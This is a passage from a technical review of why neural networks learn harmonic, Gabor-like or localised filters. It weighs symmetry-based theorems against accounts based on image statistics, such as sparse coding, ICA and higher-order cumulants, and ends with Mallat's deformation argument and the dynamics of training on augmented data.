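The last condition is there because of how the proof works. For small inputs, the part of the output that depends on the input is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i a_i\,|W_ix|^2=x^\dagger\Big(\sum_i a_i\,W_i^\dagger W_i\Big)x.$$

If the coefficients differ, the neurons' weights are eigenvectors of the matrix in brackets, each with a different eigenvalue. The function the network computes then determines each $W_i$ up to a phase, as unitary symmetries require. With four neurons that have orthonormal weights and equal coefficients, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, and any other orthonormal set of weights would give the same matrix.

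Pooling over positions produces exactly this exceptional case. Take four neurons on the ring, let $\sigma(z)=h(|z|^2)$ with $h(t)=t+t^2$, and let the output be the sum over the neurons:

$$\sum_{i}h\big(|(Wx)_i|^2\big).$$

One choice for $W$ is the identity matrix, which makes each neuron respond to a single pixel. Another is the Fourier matrix, whose rows are the conjugated harmonics divided by 2 to give them length 1. The term $t^2$ makes the two networks compute different functions. With $h(t)=t$ alone, both sums would equal the total of the squared pixel values.

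For the image $(1,2,0,0)$, the local network outputs $h(1)+h(4)=2+20=22$. For the shifted image $(0,1,2,0)$, the same two terms come from different neurons, and the output is again 22. In the Fourier network, the squared responses to both images are $9/4$, $5/4$, $1/4$ and $5/4$, and the output is 13.25. Both networks are invariant to every shift.

The difference appears when the last layer multiplies the four neurons by 1, 2, 3 and 4 before adding them up.

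| First layer | Last-layer weights | Output for $(1,2,0,0)$ | Output for $(0,1,2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel per neuron | all 1 | 22 | 22 |
| one pixel per neuron | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 42 | 64 |
| harmonics | all 1 | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| harmonics | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 25.125 | 25.125 |

The local network loses its invariance because a shift moves one neuron's response to another neuron, and the last layer now gives these neurons different weights. In the Fourier network, a shift changes only the phase of each response, so the output stays the same whatever the weights. Invariance determines the filters only when the weights are unequal, because then all the conditions of the theorem hold and the filters must be harmonics.

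A layer can thus contribute to invariance in two ways. Each neuron can be invariant on its own, up to a phase, or the neurons can exchange responses while later layers treat them all alike. The theorem's assumptions rule out the second way. In their 2026 theorem on invariant networks, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues allowed the neurons to be reordered and obtained filter families instead of harmonics.

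Marchetti and colleagues call their condition on the coefficients generic, meaning that almost any random choice satisfies it. But the coefficients in a convolutional network are not random, because pooling treats all positions equally. The pooled output is therefore invariant for any filter, yet convolutional networks supply much of the evidence for universality.

The weights of the local network also contain no information about the group. Its output is 22 for all 24 orderings of the pixels, including $(1,0,2,0)$, for which the Fourier network gives 15.25. Sanborn and colleagues make the same criticism of pooling in deep networks, which they say is invariant to changes that destroy the structure of an image, such as scrambling the pixels.

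### Real weights and the ReLU

An example shows that invariance need not lead to harmonics. Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022), in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, listed every way in which an ordinary ReLU network with real weights and one hidden layer can be invariant to any finite group of rotations, reflections or permutations of its inputs. They assumed only that the whole network is invariant, not that its layers are equivariant.

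They first removed redundancies, such as two neurons that could be merged into one. In the remaining network, the group can only reorder the hidden neurons and reverse the signs of their weights. Every invariant network is then a sum of basic blocks, plus a linear term. In each block, the neurons' weights are transformed copies of a single filter, up to sign, and the last layer weights these neurons equally. The theorem on deep networks excludes this equal weighting, but here it follows from invariance and is not a design choice.

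For the six shifts of a ring of six pixels, there are six kinds of block:

| Hidden neurons in the block | Form of the filter |
|---|---|
| 6 | $(a,b,c,d,e,f)$ |
| 3 | $(a,b,c,a,b,c)$ |
| 3 | $(a,b,c,-a,-b,-c)$ |
| 2 | $(a,b,a,b,a,b)$ |
| 1 | $(a,a,a,a,a,a)$ |
| 1 | $(a,-a,a,-a,a,-a)$ |

The two single-neuron blocks contain the two real harmonics, the uniform and alternating patterns. In these blocks, invariance determines everything about the filter except its strength, as in the one-neuron proof. In the other four blocks, invariance leaves some or all of the filter values free. The filter for the six-neuron block could be a cosine, but it could also be zero everywhere except at two neighbouring pixels.

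For real ReLU networks with one hidden layer, invariance therefore produces families of filters but leaves their shape largely undetermined. The families of rotated edge detectors in trained image networks fit this pattern better than they fit the theorem about harmonics, because each detector responds to its own range of angles and a rotation shifts the response from one detector to the next. The result covers only exact invariance in networks with one hidden layer. Agrawal and Ostrowski leave deeper networks for future work because the redundancies in their weights are harder to describe.

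### Localised filters

Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory uses complex weights, which are unusual in machine learning, and suggest looking for a version over the real numbers. They also don't know how many other models have unitary symmetries, and in particular whether the theory can cover attention, the operation at the core of transformers.

The theory's most important limit for image networks is that it does not produce localised features such as Gabor filters. The equation $W_{j+1}=cW_j$ with $|c|=1$ gives every weight in a filter the same magnitude, whereas a Gabor filter's weights fade away from its centre. A network with Gabor filters must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions. It may be only approximately invariant, or it may achieve invariance by pooling over many shifted copies.

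Marchetti and colleagues suspect that groupoids could extend the theory to such filters. A groupoid is like a group, except that one can compose only some pairs of its elements. Suppose each element moves a feature from one particular position to another. Moving it from position 3 to 5 and then from 5 to 6 is the same as moving it from 3 to 6, but a move from 3 to 5 cannot be followed by a move from 8 to 9. Groupoids can describe symmetries that hold only within a small region, as when an edge shifts slightly inside a patch while the rest of the scene stays still.

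They left this idea for future research, so no theorem yet derives a Gabor filter from a groupoid. Such a theorem would also have to explain how large the region is and how the filter fades towards its edge. The rival account derives both from the statistics of photographs.

Fourier features without localisation do occur in networks trained to multiply the elements of a group, but researchers have proposed more than one explanation for them. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, list several, including the symmetry of the task and the tendency of gradient descent, the standard training method, to favour simple solutions.

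## The rival account: filters shaped by image statistics

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, except at the outlines of objects, where brightness changes sharply. Neuroscientists have long tried to derive the receptive fields of the visual cortex from regularities like these, and the same argument applies to the filters of artificial networks. On this view, a filter gets its shape from the image statistics and the learning rule. The symmetry of the images is only one of those statistics, and its contribution can be calculated.

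### What shift symmetry gives on its own

If each pixel averages zero over a collection of images on the ring of four pixels, the covariance of two pixels is the average of their product. If each image is also as common as its shifted copies, shifting every image by one place leaves the collection unchanged, so pixels $i$ and $j$ have the same covariance as pixels $i+1$ and $j+1$. The covariance table $C$ therefore repeats along its diagonals, like the weight table of an equivariant layer. Its entries are $a$ for a pixel with itself, $b$ for neighbours and $c$ for opposite pixels.

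Multiplying an image by $C$ is a convolution, which only multiplies each harmonic by a number. The harmonics are therefore the eigenvectors of $C$, with eigenvalues $a+2b+c$ for $h_0$, $a-c$ for $h_1$ and $h_3$, and $a-2b+c$ for $h_2$. Statisticians call the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix principal components. These are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its pattern. With $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0.2$, so that nearby pixels are alike, the variances are 2.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and the slowest wave, $h_0$, has the largest variance.

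The same holds for a ring of any size. Because of shift symmetry, the principal components of the images are waves that cover the whole image, and the content of the images affects only their variances.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches of nature photographs. None of the components was localised. The first few looked oriented, but only because each combined a few slow waves. Components computed from cloudy noise looked identical. This noise contained no objects, but it had the same strength at each frequency as the photographs, with the waves randomly shifted.

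Pairwise covariances fix the average strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. Olshausen and Field (1996) explain in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that a sharp edge exists only because waves of many frequencies line up at one place. Capturing lines also requires statistics of at least three pixels at a time. Olshausen and Field measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart in an image of squiggly lines, then generated a new image with the same pair statistics. The lines disappeared, but they came back when the generated image matched the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks of pixels.

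Two collections of images on the ring illustrate the same point. The first consists of all shifts of the spot $(2,0,0,0)$ and their negatives, and the second consists of all shifts of $(1,1,1,-1)$ and their negatives. The images within each collection are equally common. Both collections are symmetric under shifts, every pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two pixels are correlated. Their covariance matrices are therefore identical, so no method that uses only covariances can distinguish the spots from the patterns that fill the ring.

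### Sparse coding and independent components

Higher-order statistics do separate them. One such statistic is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a quantity divided by its squared variance (for a quantity with mean zero). It is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and higher for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Apply a filter $w$ of length 1 to the two collections. The responses have variance 1 in every case, but their kurtosis depends on the filter:

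| Filter | Kurtosis on the spots | Kurtosis on $(1,1,1,-1)$ and its shifts |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,0)$ | 4 | 1 |
| $(1,0,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(1,1,1,1)/2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1,1,-1)/2$ | 1 | 4 |

On the spots the kurtosis is $4(w_0^4+w_1^4+w_2^4+w_3^4)$, which is largest when only one weight is nonzero. A method that maximises kurtosis would therefore find a localised filter on the spots and a filter covering the whole ring on the other collection, although the two collections have the same symmetry and covariances.

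Sparse coding uses this kind of information. Olshausen and Field write an image $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$ and minimise

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The bracket is the reconstruction error. The function $S$, for example $S(u)=|u|$, penalizes activity. With this choice and $\sigma=1$, two coefficients of about 0.71 have a total penalty of about 1.41, while a single coefficient of 1 has the same sum of squares and a penalty of only 1, so the penalty favors concentrating activity in few patterns. For each image, the algorithm finds the best coefficients, then changes each pattern slightly, in proportion to its coefficient and to the part of the image that the reconstruction missed.

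Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels when each image contained a few active pixels, waves covering the whole patch when the images were sums of a few such waves, and Gabor functions when the images were sums of Gabor functions. The algorithm therefore has no built-in preference for localised patterns.

Then they trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a limited range of stripe widths. On average they were 1.3 times as long as wide and responded to a frequency range of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 2 and 1.5 for simple cells, the neurons of the primary visual cortex with Gabor-like receptive fields. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7 for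 random patterns, and the reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the variance of the images.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose responses are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. In the spot collection, the responses of the cosine and sine filters are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) applied a form of ICA to natural scenes and found edge filters. An earlier version (Bell and Sejnowski, 1996) describes some of them as Gabor-like and compares the ICA filters with principal components and whitening filters, which also make the responses uncorrelated. The ICA filters had the sparser responses. However, *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*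 cites work by Ringach that found important differences between ICA filters and the receptive fields of macaque simple cells.

### One learning rule behind many models

These methods pursue different goals and arrive at similar filters. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, trace this to a shared learning rule. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The nonlinear version changes the weights of a neuron by

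$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $f$ is some nonlinear function, while the overall length of $w$ stays fixed. In sparse coding with a single neuron, the nonlinearity lies in the neuron's response, which ignores weak inputs. In ICA the neuron responds linearly and the nonlinearity lies in the rule that changes its weights. Several models of plasticity in biological neurons reduce to the same formula.

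The rule moves the weights towards a filter that maximises the average of $F(w\cdot x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. If $f(u)=u$, this average is half the variance of the responses, and the neuron learns the leading principal component. If $f(u)=u^3$, the average is a quarter of the mean fourth power of the responses. Maximising it then means maximising kurtosis when the data are uncorrelated with equal variances, as in the two collections on the ring.

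Brito and Gerstner tested ten functions on patches of natural photographs that they had whitened, so that all pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variances. Seven of the functions produced localised, oriented edge filters. With their signs reversed, the same seven produced random-looking patterns, because the rule then selects the least sparse responses. The linear function produced no particular pattern, and two symmetric functions, with $f(u)=f(-u)$, produced localised filters without an orientation. A single neuron was enough, so a localised filter does not require competition between neurons. Competition does matter for variety among the filters, and it also mattered for localisation when the photographs were only partly whitened. In that case, four neurons learned something close to principal components, and localised filters appeared only with 50 neurons or more.

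Photographs are nearly symmetric under shifts but not under rotations, and the learned filters reflected this. The average of $F$ did not depend on the filter's position in the patch, except near the borders, and neurons trained alone ended up at random positions. The average did vary with orientation, and all five functions that Brito and Gerstner examined in detail favoured horizontal and vertical edges. Most neurons trained alone learned one or the other. In a network of 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another, however, the filters covered all combinations of position and orientation.

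Many functions $f$ give the same result, so Brito and Gerstner caution that finding oriented filters in a brain or a model does little to show which learning rule produced them. This robustness could also explain universality. Networks that differ in design and training may learn similar first-layer filters because they all train on photographs.

### Local filters from a classification task

The models so far learn without labels, but AlexNet learned its filters by classifying photographs. As in those models, gradient descent on a task changes a neuron's weights by the input times a nonlinear function of its response, but here the function also depends on the correct answer and on the other neurons. The question is whether this supervised training finds localised filters without any explicit reward for sparseness or independence.

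Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network on artificial images in which they could control the higher-order statistics. They first drew a smooth random image $z$ of 28 by 28 pixels from a Gaussian distribution, with opposite edges joined so that shifts are an exact symmetry. Nearby pixels of $z$ were correlated, and the correlation faded over a distance $\xi$. They then passed each pixel through a function that levels off at both ends:

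$$x_{i}=\frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z_{i}/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)}.$$

The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When the gain $g$ is small, the function is almost a straight line and the image remains a Gaussian blur. When $g$ is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp borders.

The network had to distinguish two classes of images, with correlation lengths of 2.8 and 5.6 pixels. It had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and each neuron had a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels, so nothing in the design favoured small filters or shared weights. After training, it classified over 98 per cent of images correctly. About half of the neurons detected the longer correlations, and each of these had weights far from zero only in one small region of the image. The others learned rapidly oscillating patterns made of a few waves.

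To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

For filters with norm 1, it equals the sum of fourth powers that gave the kurtosis on the spots. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 1/784 (about 0.001) if all 784 weights are equal. During training it became large for half of the neurons and stayed very small for the rest.

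The control experiment used Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance as the original images of each class. These images are just as symmetric under shifts, but they have no sharp borders. The same network classified them almost as accurately, but no neuron became localised. All the weights became mixtures of a few waves, some slow and some fast. Since the two experiments had the same symmetry, covariances and network, only the higher-order statistics can explain the difference.

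The localised filters were also spread over the whole image. In a one-dimensional version with 100 pixels and 301 neurons, they tiled the input and were roughly shifted copies of one another. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a convolutional network on the same task, with filters between 9 and 59 pixels wide, and it learned much the same filters. The fully connected network had thus learned something close to the weight sharing that engineers build into convolutional networks.

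The localised filters appeared late in training. In a smaller network, the error curves for the original images and their Gaussian counterparts were the same at first, then separated at about the time the weights began to localise. Gradient descent apparently learns from the covariances first and the higher-order statistics afterwards.

A simplified model with one neuron shows why. For a neuron whose response function is a cubic polynomial, and leaving out a term of higher order, the weights change at the rate

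$$\dot w=\frac12\sum_{\mu}\Big[(c_2^\mu+c_4\,q^\mu)\,C^\mu w+c_4\,\Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes3}\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ labels the two classes, $C^\mu$ is the covariance matrix, $q^\mu$ is the variance of the neuron's weighted sum, and $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ are numbers that do not depend on the position of a weight. For every set of four pixels, the fourth-order cumulant $\Delta T^\mu$ gives the average product of their values minus the part that the covariances account for. It is zero for Gaussian images.

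Because the images are symmetric under shifts, the harmonics are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. The first term therefore makes each harmonic grow or shrink without mixing it with others, and the weights end up containing only a few harmonics. When Ingrosso and Goldt solved the equation numerically without the cumulant, the weights never localised, however large the gain. With the cumulant, they localised more as the gain increased. One can split the cumulant into a sum of simple terms, each built from a single pattern over the pixels. For sharp images, the strongest of these patterns were localised bumps, and when Ingrosso and Goldt varied the correlation length, the width of the neuron's filter changed with the width of the bumps.

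The cumulant is also shift-symmetric, so no position is better than any other, and where the bump forms depends on the random starting weights. In this setting, the symmetry explains why there are copies of the filter at all positions, but each copy is local because of the higher-order statistics.

Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify real photographs do not develop localised filters without special measures, such as removing weights during training. Their explanation also needs a lot of data, because the pattern in the cumulant emerges only from many samples. Convolutional networks partly avoid this problem because each small filter trains on every patch of every image.

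### Which statistic produces localisation

"Non-Gaussian" covers a vast range of distributions, and not all of them lead to localised filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, looked for the property that does. They kept the task of telling short from long correlations and reduced the network to one neuron with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, which should be 0 for one class and 1 for the other. For a large number of pixels, early in training, they derived the equation

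$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. If the pixels have variance 1, the entry for pixel $i$ in the large bracket is the correlation between that pixel and the neuron's weighted sum over images of class 1. We can call it $a_i$.

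The second term uses only covariances and mainly keeps the weights from growing without limit. Localisation comes from the function $\varphi$, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier:

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb E\!\left[X\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a\,X}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right].$$

Here $X$ is the value of a single pixel in class 1. Its distribution, called the marginal distribution, is the same for every pixel because of shift symmetry. The equation depends on the higher-order statistics only through this distribution.

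If the pixel values are Gaussian, the formula simplifies to $\varphi(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;a$, a straight line. If they can only be $1$ or $-1$, the curve bends upwards. At a correlation of 0.2, both versions give 0.16. At 0.5 they give 0.40 and 0.44, and at 0.8 they give 0.64 and 0.82. With two-valued pixels, the weights in a region that already correlates strongly with the neuron grow disproportionately fast, so this region outgrows the others and a bump forms. This disproportionate growth doesn't happen with Gaussian pixels.

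For small correlations and pixels with variance 1, expanding the formula gives

$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\left(a-\frac{\kappa}{6}\,a^3\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis of a single pixel, which is its kurtosis minus 3. The curve bends upwards if $\kappa$ is negative and downwards if it is positive. Lufkin and colleagues therefore predicted that a single neuron becomes localised if the excess kurtosis of the marginal distribution is sufficiently negative, and doesn't if it is sufficiently positive. The lowest possible value is $-2$, for pixels that take two opposite values equally often.

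They tested the prediction on the images used by Ingrosso and Goldt, on a family of distributions with adjustable kurtosis, and on the Ising model from physics, a chain of two-valued units that tend to agree with their neighbours.

| Data | Excess kurtosis of a pixel | What learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | $-2$ | one neuron | localised |
| adjustable | $-1.17$ | 10 neurons, both layers trained | mostly localised |
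| adjustable | $-0.93$ | 10 neurons, first layer trained | localised |
| Ingrosso and Goldt's, very low gain | close to 0 | one neuron | waves |
| adjustable | $3.28$ | 10 neurons | waves |
| adjustable | $7.66$ | ICA | localised |

With one neuron, 30 random starts at each setting gave almost the same inverse participation ratio, so the data, rather than the starting weights, determined whether the filter localised. The equation also predicted where the filter would localise. On the Ising data, the calculated and trained filters peaked at the same pixel in 26 of 28 runs.

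Elliptical data can be non-Gaussian without producing localised filters. Each sample is a random point on an ellipsoid, with up to one dimension per pixel, multiplied by a random length. The Gaussian distribution is one example, and others have far more extreme values. The responses of any two filters to such data have the same distribution apart from scale. Directions therefore differ only in variance, and under shift symmetry the covariance favours waves. Lufkin and colleagues proved that the steady states of the single neuron are then sinusoids, under a mild condition on the covariances. They trained the neuron on three kinds of elliptical data with 40 pixels, including one for which its weighted sum has infinite kurtosis. Each time the weights formed a sinusoid, with deviations between 4 and 10 per cent. The marginal distribution is a reliable guide only if distant pixels are nearly independent,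 which need not hold for elliptical data.

ICA produced localised filters at an excess kurtosis of $7.66$, where the amplifier predicts waves. ICA needs responses that are non-Gaussian in either direction, whereas the ReLU neuron needs pixels with negative excess kurtosis. The statistical account therefore includes at least two mechanisms that can give different results for the same images, and Lufkin and colleagues leave a comparison on natural images to future work. Their neurons also showed no preference for an orientation. The classification models explain why a filter is local, but the striped, tilted form of a Gabor filter has so far appeared in models trained on natural photographs.

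### Filters from gradients

Another line of work starts from real image networks and looks for a formula that their filters satisfy. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose one that they call the convolutional neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one then checks). Write the filters of a layer as the rows of a matrix $W$. The matrix $W^TW$ has an entry for every two positions in the filter and records how the weights at those positions vary together across filters. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) had already found that such matrices are highly structured in trained networks. The ansatz connects them with the network's gradients:

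$$W^TW\;\propto\;\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{\text{patches}}\nabla G\,(\nabla G)^T.$$

Here $G$ is the network's output as a function of the layer's input, and $\nabla G$ lists how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel of the patch. The sum is large for pixels that most affect the output. According to the ansatz, these pixels also have the largest weights.

For AlexNet and VGG13, both trained on ImageNet, the entries of the two matrices correlated at more than 0.9 in every layer. Correlations were also high for the other VGG networks, for ResNets and for a smaller network trained on five image collections. Training raised the correlations. Larger filters lowered them slightly, and max pooling raised them.

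The high correlations are less surprising once we write out the gradient. If the layer's outputs for a patch $v$ are $Wv$, the chain rule gives $\nabla G=W^Tu$, where $u$ lists how sensitive the later layers are to each filter's output. The right-hand side is then $W^TAW$, where $A$ is the sum of all the matrices $uu^T$. The matrix $W$ appears on both sides, and the ansatz holds whenever $A$ is proportional to the identity. The ansatz is thus a condition that a trained network satisfies, and it does not predict the weights from the images alone. Beaglehole and colleagues prove the ansatz for a network trained for one step of gradient descent from zero weights. After that step, however, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, the sum of all the patches weighted by their labels. For a network with many different filters, the evidence is experimental.

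The matrix $W^TW$ also doesn't determine the individual filters, because rotating the set of filters, so that each new filter is a mixture of the old ones, leaves it unchanged. On the ring, for example, a layer with one pixel per neuron and a layer with one harmonic per neuron both give the identity matrix (with a conjugate transpose for the complex weights). The ansatz can therefore predict which directions in a patch matter, but not whether a network represents them by Gabor filters or by waves.

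A further experiment replaces the neural network with a kernel machine, which classifies a new image by adding up the labels of all the training images, weighted by their similarity to it. Beaglehole and colleagues measured the similarity of two patches $u$ and $v$ as a function of $u^TMv$. They started with the identity matrix for $M$, fitted the machine, replaced $M$ with the fitted machine's average $\nabla G(\nabla G)^T$, and repeated the fit and update. Directions to which the output was sensitive therefore counted for more in the next round.

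On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the leading eigenvectors of $M$ became edge detectors. The same matrix also detected edges in ImageNet photographs, which have different subjects and a higher resolution. On other datasets, the eigenvectors often resembled Gabor filters at several angles. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 81.4 to 85.0 per cent, and to 87.3 per cent when the procedure ran over several layers. A network with three convolutional layers reached 84.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

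Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors come from the task and not from the architecture. Their experiment supports this in part, because their kernel machine has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent on weights. But it still compares images patch by patch and uses the same matrix $M$ at every position, so it has the locality and shift symmetry of a convolutional layer built in, while the edges came from the photographs.

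### The reply from small deformations

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat derives localised filters from symmetry after all, by adding a requirement. Shifts are not the only changes that leave a picture's content alone. Handwriting varies in slant and width, and a face seen from a slightly different angle is stretched in some places and squeezed in others. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, therefore requires a description of an image to be invariant to shifts and also stable under small deformations. A deformation moves the point $x$ by a displacement $\tau(x)$, and the description $\Phi(f)$ of the image $f$ may change by at most

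$$\lVert\Phi(f)-\Phi(f_\tau)\rVert\le K\,\lVert f\rVert\,\Big(\sup|\nabla\tau|+\sup|H\tau|\Big),$$

where $f_\tau$ is the deformed image, $K$ is a constant, and $\nabla\tau$ and $H\tau$ are the first and second derivatives of the displacement. Moving the whole image by any distance makes the right-hand side zero. Stretching it slightly allows a slight change.

The sizes of the Fourier coefficients, which a neuron with harmonic weights measures, are invariant to shifts but fail this test. Consider a wave that goes round a ring of 200 pixels 50 times. Stretching it by about 2 per cent turns it into a wave that goes round 49 times. Different harmonics are at right angles to each other, so the response of a neuron tuned to 50 falls from its maximum to zero. The same stretch would turn a wave that goes round once into one that goes round 0.98 times, and the response of the neuron tuned to it would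 barely change. The change in the Fourier description is proportional to the frequency, which can be as high as we like, so no constant $K$ is large enough.

Localised filters solve the problem because they measure frequency less precisely. A patch 8 pixels wide on this ring responds almost equally to frequencies that differ by much less than $200/8=25$, so a change from 50 to 49 barely affects its response. Mallat uses wavelets, waves confined to a patch whose width is proportional to the spacing of the stripes. For images, each wavelet comes in several rotated copies. If the wave fades out along a Gaussian curve, the wavelet has the form of a Gabor filter.

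A wavelet's response moves when the image moves, so it is not yet invariant. Averaging the response over positions would give zero, since positive and negative parts cancel. Mallat first takes the absolute value and then averages over a window of $2^J$ pixels:

$$|f*\psi_{j,k}|*\phi_J,$$

where $\psi_{j,k}$ is the wavelet of scale $j$ and angle $k$, and $\phi_J$ is the averaging filter. The averaging discards fine detail. To recover it, the method applies wavelets again to the absolute values before averaging, then again to the result, and so on. This is a convolutional network with fixed filters, which Mallat calls a scattering transform, and he proved that it satisfies the stability condition for suitable wavelets.

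In a later review, *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat (2016) argues that shifts are weak symmetries because two numbers describe any shift of an image, whereas deformations can vary in unlimited ways and so constrain a classifier far more. Deformations are symmetries only locally. A small change of slant leaves a handwritten digit the same, but a larger one may turn it into another digit, and the limit differs from digit to digit. The theorem on invariant networks, which gives harmonics, assumes an exact finite group and so does not account for this constraint. The groupoids that Marchetti and colleagues suggest would be another way to describe symmetries of limited range.

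The argument explains why localised filters at many scales and angles are a good choice, but it does not establish that they are the only one. Blurring an image is also stable under deformations, and Mallat rules it out because it loses information, so the result depends on how much detail the description has to keep. He also requires that few of a wavelet's responses to an image be large, which is a claim about photographs and brings back sparseness. He studies which architecture would work well and does not study how the weights are learned.

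Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment gives a reason to doubt that stability under deformations localises filters during training. Their two classes differ only in correlation length. For both the Gaussian images and the images with sharp borders, stretching an image to twice its size turns an example of one class into an example of the other, while a slight stretch is harmless. Any need for stability would therefore have been the same in the two experiments, yet only the network trained on images with sharp borders learned localised filters.

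## Does symmetric data make a trained network symmetric?

The theorems of Marchetti and colleagues and of Shahverdi and colleagues assume that a network is already invariant and do not explain how an ordinary network becomes invariant. Photographs are roughly symmetric under shifts and mirroring, and engineers often make a training set more symmetric by data augmentation. If every image appears equally often in all its transformed versions, the data favor no version over another, and the average of many trained networks is symmetric. A single network trained on the same data can still end up asymmetric.

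### Gradient descent near symmetric weights

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, compared training on augmented data with training a network whose layers are equivariant by design. They assumed full augmentation, which averages the loss over all transformations in the group with equal weight. As with the single neuron on the ring, transforming the input has the same effect on the loss as transforming the weights the other way. The augmented loss is therefore

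$$R_{\text{aug}}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}R(g\cdot A),$$

where $A$ stands for all the weights, $g\cdot A$ for their transformed version and $R$ for the loss on the original data. This function has the same value at $A$ and at every transformed copy of $A$.

Weights $A$ are symmetric if $g\cdot A=A$ for every $g$, which means every layer is equivariant. At such weights, the gradient of the augmented loss is the ordinary gradient averaged over the group, and this average is symmetric. A step of gradient descent therefore keeps symmetric weights symmetric.

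The argument needs a loss that treats all transformations alike, nonlinear functions that commute with the group, as the ReLU does with shifts, and an architecture compatible with the symmetry. Suppose a layer's 3 by 3 filters can have a weight in the top left corner but not in all the other corners. Averaging such a filter over quarter turns puts weights where the layer cannot have any, so the argument fails. Ordinary square filters don't have this problem.

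Even when all the conditions hold, the symmetric weights may be unstable, like a ball on the crest of a ridge. Nordenfors and colleagues construct a one-layer network that behaves this way. Its smallest version has two inputs, two weights $a$ and $b$, and the output $e^{ax_1+bx_2}$. The group swaps the inputs, so the network is invariant exactly when $a=b$. The label is $+1$ for the inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and $-1$ for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the data are exactly symmetric. The loss for each example is minus the label times the output, and its average over the four examples works out to

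$$R(a,b)=\sinh a\,\sinh b,\qquad \sinh a=\tfrac12\,(e^{a}-e^{-a}).$$

If $a=b$, the loss is $\sinh^2a$. Gradient descent then leads to $a=b=0$, where the network ignores its inputs and always outputs 1. If $a=-b$, the loss is $-\sinh^2a$, which falls as the weights move away from zero. Near zero, the sum $a+b$ shrinks during training while the difference $a-b$ grows exponentially. If the weights start at $0.005$ and $-0.005$, the difference grows a hundredfold in about 4.5 units of training time.

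At $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the network outputs 7.4 for $(1,-1)$ and only 0.14 for $(-1,1)$, although both inputs have the label $+1$. Its loss is $-1.38$, compared with 0 at the symmetric point. With only two weights, the network reaches a lower loss by fitting one of the two mirror-image inputs than by treating them equally.

Nordenfors and colleagues prove in general that augmented training and built-in equivariance have the same symmetric points where the gradient is zero. If such a point is strictly stable under augmented training, it is also stable when equivariance is built in, but the converse can fail, as it does here.

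They measured the drift in small convolutional networks that classified MNIST digits. For 250 epochs (passes through the data), they forced every layer to be equivariant to quarter turns. They then removed the constraint and continued training on augmented data. After 50 more epochs of gradient descent on the whole dataset, networks with cross-shaped filters, which are compatible with the rotations, were within about $10^{-7}$ of the symmetric weights. When each update used 25 or 100 images, the distance settled around $10^{-3}$, and when each used a single image, the weights moved far from the symmetric ones. Under gradient descent on the whole dataset, networks with skewed filters, which are incompatible with the rotations, drifted much further than those with cross-shaped filters.

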